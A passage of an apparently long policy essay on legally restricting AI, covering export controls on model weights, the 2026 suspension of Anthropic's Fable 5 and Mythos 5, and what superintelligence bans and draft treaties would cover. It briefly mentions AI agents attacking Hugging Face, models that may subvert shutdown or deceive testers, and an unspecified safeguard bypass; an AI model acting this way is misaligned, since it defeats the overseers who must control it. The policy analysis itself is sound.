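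The Dutch government used a stronger tool, export control. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under the European Union's dual-use rules and needed a licence. He applied under protest and got the licence within days, but his employer challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemptions for basic research and public information did not apply. An appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the manuscript had needed a licence.

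Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so the licence could protect only the details. Officials still had a chance to keep those details from spreading, because only a few authors, reviewers and editors had the complete methods.

### Code as speech

American courts have been less willing to let the government license computer code. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1994 it let an engineer, Philip Karn, export Bruce Schneier's cryptography textbook, which had source code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

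Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without asking for a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeal court panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form that people write and read, to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and no further ruling followed. Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying protection to object code, the form that a machine executes, but the panel expressly left that question open.

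Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar complaint about restrictions on posting encryption programs for his students. In April 2000 another appeal court agreed in his case that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers source code, but it added that judges must consider what the code does. In 2001 a third court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, though people still printed the program on T-shirts. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but they relied on the earlier ruling to allow the order because it was aimed at what the program did.

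The dispute over 3D-printed guns tested the same ideas on a weapon. In May 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol, the Liberator. The State Department ordered it to take them down a few days later, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2016 an appeal court, citing national security, refused to suspend the order, but it did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. A later rule again required licences to post some ready-to-print files online. The files stayed easy to find throughout the dispute.

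### Putting weights on the control list

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added model weights to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any destination would have required a licence. Officials would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

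The control exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the largest open-weight model, because requiring a licence for them would have protected little that a foreign buyer could not already download. The control would therefore have weakened whenever someone released a larger open-weight model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was cancelling this export rule. Legally, the announcement was only a promise not to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the entry for weights was formally removed on 19 November 2026. Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under it.

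### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government later controlled AI models much more directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any country or any "foreign person". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

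Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went to selected customers with some of the safeguards removed. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

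Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's warning about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says that the company had seen the method find only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

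The letter cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

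It was also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might control:

| Object of control | Who would be affected | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly foreign employees who handle them | The clearest fit, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs | Users who obtain them, for example working attack code | Arguable, if the output is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
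| Any use of the running model | All foreign customers and employees | Doubtful, since using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export |

The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export-control law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict ordinary access at all.

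The Commerce Department could have argued that access to a model reveals its technology because a rival can train its own model on the answers, an argument the Harvard Law Review calls unconvincing. A skilled programmer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Legion LegalTech, a California software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, but no judge decided the matter. Three days later, Lutnick let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government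 on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then dropped its case.

The order lasted 18 days and showed that a government can have a frontier model switched off within hours. That was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Anthropic had released them, the export rules might not have applied, since they exempt widely distributed software. The shutdown didn't remove what customers had already learned from the models.

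The order was also not a ban like those in the chemical and biological treaties, because it aimed to keep the models away from foreigners. American citizens lost access only because Anthropic had no practical way to tell them apart from foreigners. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request, without a published order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

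In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls on remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide more computing power than roughly 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. That much computing power could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about 38 days. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule, because the bill on remote access has still not passed. The rule also removed model weights from the control list, so American AI export controls now focus even more on hardware.

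### Information that does the work itself

Someone would still have had to put the descriptions in Morland's article and Fouchier's paper into practice, whereas a copied model can be running within a day or so. That leaves much less time to stop misuse, so the safety case for controlling model weights is stronger than the case for censoring a scientific paper.

The free-speech objection to controlling weights is probably weaker as well. Bernstein won because cryptographers read source code, whereas nobody learns much by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes the related point about copyright that no human writes weights the way programmers write the source code from which a computer produces object code. The paper leaves the First Amendment question open. Mark and Scher think the amendment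 probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

A court could still disagree. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine how a model works or check a claimed result, and this is a normal form of scientific communication. The DVD case suggests that judges might accept this and still allow the restriction because of what the file can do. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for model releases to survive a free speech challenge, but they say Congress would first have to pass a law giving an agency the power to license. The June order had no such law behind it and relied on statutes written for other purposes.

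The older cases also suggest when such a system could work. Nuclear secrecy lasted as long as it did because most people with the information worked for the government or its contractors, held security clearances and could go to prison for disclosing it. The few companies holding the leading closed models' weights already have commercial reasons to guard them. Requiring a licence to release, sell or transfer those weights would be a fairly ordinary extension of existing law. Recovering weights after publication would be much harder, because copies can spread within days, as the Liberator files did.

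### Forbidding the research itself

Some proposals for an AI ban would also restrict research into better training methods. This would require much more than secrecy laws provide. The Atomic Energy Act controls who may learn about nuclear weapons, but American laboratories have continued to design them. A scientist under a secrecy order may usually keep working. Even the pause in funding for bird flu experiments left private laboratories free to fund their own.

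Laws that forbid research usually prohibit a physical act. Since 1990, for example, British law has made it a crime to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. An inspector can look for the embryo, and biologists may still think and write about later development. A comparable AI law could forbid certain experiments on large clusters of chips, but a new training method may begin as a page of mathematics or a test on one computer, which that law would not cover.

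Classifying the results would face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government would block speech before it occurs, and say officials would have to show that disclosure posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. One judge found that Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb met this test. The government would find it much harder to meet for an ordinary AI paper, because the danger may come from many small improvements. Suppose that each of 14 papers describes a way to cut the computation needed for training by 5%. Together they would cut it by about half (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), yet no single paper would come close to meeting the test. Signing a treaty would not remove the problem, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

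Any country would struggle with the number of papers. Researchers submitted more than 20,000 to a single AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. Someone would have to decide which of them helped to build prohibited systems and which helped to translate speech or detect tumours, and many would do both. Officials could not simply publish a detailed list of forbidden ideas, because cheats could use it to find them.

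Censorship cannot remove what researchers already know. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to other governments. They set up a centre in Moscow that opened in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of these scientists to do civilian work. A similar programme for AI would have to compete with companies that pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

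Secrecy could also make a treaty harder to verify. Governments classify nuclear research to hide it from their rivals, but a country that had promised to stop AI research would need to convince its rivals that it had stopped. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing papers on training methods, American analysts could not tell whether the researchers had obeyed the ban or moved to a secret project.

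## What exactly would an AI ban prohibit?

Research is only one of the things that people calling for an AI ban want to prohibit. The best-known demand does not specify which of them it would cover. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would keep the ban until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an American bill, quotes its wording in support of a different measure, a halt to building data centres.

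The Statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not define a breach. "Development" might start with an idea, a building permit or the first day of training. People can sign the Statement without agreeing on which, and this probably helped it attract support, but inspectors and courts would need a definition.

Even the word "superintelligence" needs a definition. In September 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If a ban didn't define superintelligence, an American official who followed that usage could apply it to all AI, including simple tools such as spelling checkers.

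The table lists the main things a ban could prohibit, roughly in the order they appear in an AI system's life. If the ban were a treaty, a state would also breach it by doing any of these things itself or by letting its companies do them.

| Object of the ban | What an inspector would look at | Who would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Building sites, power connections | The builder or owner |
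| Large groups of chips outside declared sites | Buildings, sales records | The chips' owner |
| Research into better training methods | Papers, code, interviews with staff | Researchers and their employers |
| Training runs above a certain size | Chip logs, power use, training code | The developer |
| Models with certain abilities | Test results | The developer, perhaps unknowingly |
| Models that nobody can control | Shutdown tests, incident records | The developer, perhaps unknowingly |
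| Possession of weights | Storage drives, access records | Anyone with a copy |
| Deployment | Public services, customer contracts | The company offering the model |

### Buildings, chips and ideas

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill dates from 25 March 2026 and has not become law. Officials could detect most violations by visiting data centre sites.

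A moratorium on new data centres limits how far computing power can grow, but anyone could still train a dangerous model in an existing one. It would also block a data centre that a hospital group wanted for reading scans. The sponsors want to do more than prevent superintelligence, and the law they are waiting for must also protect workers, privacy and civil rights. The moratorium therefore puts pressure on Congress as well as on AI companies.

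A ban could also let people keep their chips but control where they put them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give members 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to a new international agency. Chips count as a group if they share a site, work together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. A university that kept three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in an undeclared basement would put its government in breach, even if astronomers used them only to classify galaxies. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) concentrates risky work in a similar way, by confining most production of Schedule 1 chemicals to one small facility in each country.

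The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the same size threshold for chip clusters. It would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for spreading one training run over hundreds of small sites might be restricted on the second ground even if it did nothing to make models more capable. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

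The If Anyone Builds It draft lists the methods it covers, including a model's architecture, the procedures for adjusting its weights, data preparation and the division of work among chips. It leaves out prompting and other techniques that do not change the weights. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could redraw the limits of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it. An immediate change would be far quicker than the 20 months CWC members took to list the Novichok agents, but it would be hard on researchers, because legal work could become an offence the next day.

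### Size instead of purpose

A 2023 open letter, which the summary of the data-centre bill also quotes, asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading model, but OpenAI had not published how much computation it took to train, and later proposals replaced the comparison with a number.

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same training limits as MIRI's agreement, 10²⁴ FLOP for a new run and 10²³ FLOP for further training. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance through its government, hand over all the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline repeatedly. The agency could also ask for copies of the partly trained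 model and halt the run if it saw worrying abilities.

The draft treaty also states that development exceeding the limits without the agency's permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under the CWC, a waterworks with 600 tonnes of chlorine would have a chance to explain what it was for. But a company that secretly trained a very large model to look for cancer drugs would still be treated in law as having tried to build superintelligence, even if it showed inspectors every document it had.

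Such a presumption means inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended, which is very difficult for AI. It also covers well-meaning developers whose models turn out to be dangerous, whom a test of purpose would exempt. But it could treat a careless university as an enemy of mankind. A milder version could let the developer rebut the presumption, but that would bring back the arguments about intent that the drafters wanted to avoid.

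A developer with a harmless project could first apply for an exemption. The Executive Council could authorise larger runs, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, by a two-thirds vote if the director-general considered them safe. It could also send inspectors to a suspicious site by a simple majority. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, but none would have a veto. That would be a large concession by the permanent members, who can block an inquiry into a suspected breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

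The most detailed bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sets a higher figure. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, the ban on modification would stop a company from retraining its chatbot to repair a faulty safeguard.

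After the temporary pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. American and international drafters have therefore set thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

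### What the model can do

The permanent part of the Sanders-Casar bill is based on what an AI can do, as are most definitions of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use the term for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The If Anyone Builds It draft instead defines it as AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition in S. 2938 combines superhuman performance with the ability to operate independently for long periods.

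These definitions could give different results. A system that surpassed people at every mental task but ran on one isolated computer might meet only the first. A less general system that excelled at virology and hacking might meet only the second.

Nobody can safely test whether a model is able to destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests and from expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. The developer, too, might learn what a model can do only after finishing it. The bill partly allows for this by reserving its heaviest penalties, up to 20 years in prison, for certain people who act recklessly.

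Casar has also said that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". The ban proposed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, would cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands. An inspector could test for this by ordering a model to stop under many different conditions and studying the developer's records of past incidents. A failure to stop would be informative, but a model that always stopped might be obedient, too weak to resist, or aware of the test.

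Control also depends on the instructions and software around a model. In OpenAI's tests, these made attacks on infrastructure far less likely. The same model might therefore be controllable in a company's data centre but not on a hobbyist's server. A ban on uncontrollable AI would have to either cover the model's whole setup, including the monitoring and staff, or require that the model be safe no matter who runs it. Hardly any open-weight model with a dangerous ability could meet the second requirement.

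### Copies, money and customers

Besides developing and deploying superintelligence, the bill would prohibit acquiring or distributing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the bill would also cover possession and funding.

A ban on possession would make the model file itself illegal, as Britain's law on image generators for child abuse does. It would apply to anyone who has a copy, including people who had no part in making it. Inspectors would have difficulty finding copies, because a model can fit on a portable drive. Funding is easier to trace, since a large training run costs a great deal and the money usually passes through banks. A ban on funding could apply to an investor who knew what a company was building, even if the investor did none of the work.

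Deployment is the easiest stage to observe, because a company that sells access to a model has to tell customers the model exists. But rules at this stage come too late for some dangers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban covering only public deployment would not have applied to them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to address this problem, since the new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage.

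### Agents and precursors

British campaigners want a similar law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a draft, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, that would "prohibit the development of Superintelligent AI in the UK" and "monitor and restrict" its precursors. It would also start Britain on the way to leading international negotiations. ControlAI says supportive lawmakers will introduce it soon. Alex Sobel's planned bill has the same two aims, but the government has rejected the approach, and British bills without government support rarely pass.

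ControlAI's wording would ban anyone from making one thing and let people have others under supervision, but its notice does not define the others. In 2024 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and several colleagues proposed banning AI that improves other AI or can break out of the computers it runs on, so that development would stop well short of superintelligence. Those are abilities, whereas the precursors in MIRI's agreement are mainly chips, large training runs and research.

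The CWC lets an ink maker buy thiodiglycol but treats the same substance as a chemical weapon if a state buys it to make mustard gas. The treaty therefore needs a test of purpose to determine whether a precursor is banned or only monitored.

ControlAI's "monitor and restrict" resembles the first half of this arrangement. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter. The CWC lets ink makers use thiodiglycol, a precursor, but the bill bans systems that show what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as well as superintelligence itself. Among these characteristics, Roll Call lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, meaning each version builds a better one.

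Governments have a reason to restrict some AI precursors more tightly than chemical ones. A factory has to carry out a reaction to turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas, but a model that could improve itself without human help might complete the last step itself. Chemists can also tell exactly whether a substance is thiodiglycol or mustard gas, while a model might become superintelligent through more of the same training, with no obvious boundary. If governments could not tell where the boundary was, they might want to stop development well before it.

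This argument does not apply to everything on the list. Help with designing a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, but it does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence. The same is true of deception, unless the model uses it to escape supervision. The bill seems to use one name for both steps towards an uncontrollable system and abilities that would help a human criminal. The latter are closer to the purposes the CWC already forbids, and a separate clause for them would be clearer.

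### Four systems

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular systems. The first is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published its training computation, but outside estimates put the largest models of 2025 above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the comparison assumes at least that much. The second is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The third is ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. The company says the largest version took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fourth is a hypothetical small model that takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and then goes through eight rounds of further training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each.

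The size limits would restrict which systems a developer could make after the ban began. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models that already exist.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-R1 | ESM3 | Improved small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks (MIRI's agreement) | Probably missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Able to destroy humanity (book's treaty) | Probably missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
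| Training limits in both drafts | Caught | Caught | Caught unless exempted | Missed on a literal reading |
| Sanders-Casar pause, from 10²⁵ | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Sanders-Casar superintelligence, 3 September version | Probably caught | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| Sanders-Casar superintelligence, 23 September version | Unclear | Probably missed | Missed | Probably missed |
| Sanders-Casar precursor characteristics | Probably caught | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on tests |

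ESM3 exceeds the 10²⁴ limit by 7%. Scientists have used the model to design a new fluorescent protein, but it cannot run a company or plan a coup. Under the book's draft treaty, a laboratory that trained it again without permission would still be presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The exemption for medical technology might cover the project if the Executive Council agreed, which would take two-thirds of a full council, or ten votes.

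The fourth system uses more compute than ESM3, 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but none of its nine training runs breaks a limit because the draft caps each run and not the sum. The agency could refuse to approve the later runs, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs its permission, or it could argue that all nine belong to one process. The owner could then improve the model further with better tools and longer reasoning, which do not count as training. The model might still be less capable than DeepSeek-R1, but a limit on training size does not measure capability.

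DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Training it took four times the computation that MIRI's agreement allows, but only 40% of the amount that would bring it under the American pause. Researchers could keep training models with that much computation throughout the pause, and better methods would make those models steadily more capable.

The ability clauses classify the systems differently. A protein-design model can help make medicines and perhaps toxins, so a ban on systems that assist biological weapons design might cover it. EvolutionaryScale removed some data on viruses and toxins before releasing a smaller open version. Whether such measures are enough would depend on how much help counts as "uplift". The improved small model might have no forbidden ability, or it might be excellent at hacking. Only tests could show which, and nobody would have a particular reason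 to run them.

The table has no row for ControlAI's draft because the draft's notice doesn't define superintelligence or the precursors. It also has no row for the data-centre moratorium because a developer could train all four systems in existing buildings without violating the moratorium.

### Does the bill already cover existing models?

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act narrowed its main definition within three weeks. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement of 3 September, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to that level. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general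 intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means a system that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording would have banned Astra on the day it came out.

By 23 September the definition required an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that only equals people would no longer qualify. It remains unclear what counts as a domain, and whether "human" means an average adult, as a prosecutor would prefer, or the best specialist, as OpenAI's lawyers would. A 2026 model may well know more law, medicine and chemistry than an average adult, but a leading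 surgeon or judge would still have good reason to dispute its superiority.

The clause on precursor characteristics is more likely to cover models already in use. If the capacity to deceive people or carry out an unauthorised cyberattack is enough for a system to qualify, the models behind the incidents at the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face seem to qualify. On a very broad reading, any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email has the capacity to deceive. A court might read the clause more narrowly, perhaps as covering only deception that helps a system escape control.

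The sponsors apparently want the bill to have some immediate effect. Casar said it would "immediately halt" AI abilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in building new AI, though he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but for other systems it would supervise only the removal of dangerous abilities. According to Tom's Guide, it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. A company might therefore be able to keep an existing model in a weaker form. Removal would be hard to verify, however, because failing to find an ability in testing does not prove that it is gone.

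In November both versions of the bill were still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that some employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Unfinished bills lapse in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would probably also need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, because Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

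### Close to the danger or easy to see

The things most important to ban for safety are mostly the hardest for inspectors to check. A ban on models that can destroy humanity would target the danger directly and leave protein researchers alone, but nobody can test whether a model has that ability. Inspectors could check for banned data centres with little more than a camera, but the ban would also stop some that would never have held a dangerous model. Banning an earlier stage of development also gives governments more time to act, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a big training run takes weeks or months, while someone can copy finished weights in hours.

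Suppose, for illustration, that developers plan 500 training runs a year above some limit, and that five would produce a dangerous model. Governments could forbid all 500. They could instead allow the runs and ban any model that fails a test, where the test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 2% of harmless ones. Or they could forbid runs above the limit but exempt those that pass a review, as in the book's treaty. Suppose the reviewers approve 80% of the harmless runs and 10% of the dangerous ones.

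| Rule | Harmless projects stopped each year | Dangerous models allowed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid every large run | 495 | 0 |
| Test afterwards and ban by ability | About 10 | 2 |
| Forbid, with exemptions after review | 99 | 0.5 |

The system of exemptions stops 89 more harmless projects than testing afterwards does, and prevents 1.5 more dangerous models. Exemptions are therefore the better rule if one dangerous model does at least 60 times as much harm as stopping one harmless project. Forbidding every run stops another 396 harmless projects to prevent the remaining half a dangerous model, so it makes sense only if a dangerous model does more than about 800 times as much harm. Someone who fears extinction will easily accept that figure, but someone who expects fraud and computer break-ins may not.

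The example makes the two size-based rules look better than they are, because it counts only large runs. A dangerous model below the limit would not appear in those rows. The example also assumes that developers obey, but a secret training run can escape any of the three rules.

Drafters can ban the danger in general terms and set separate rules for things that can be observed, as the CWC does with its general-purpose criterion and its schedules. Article I of the If Anyone Builds It draft bans developing superintelligence "by any means", and later articles limit chips, training and research. A government that found a way to build superintelligence on a dozen chips would violate Article I while staying within every numerical limit. Routine chip monitoring would not reveal the violation, because so few chips could be kept outside declared facilities.
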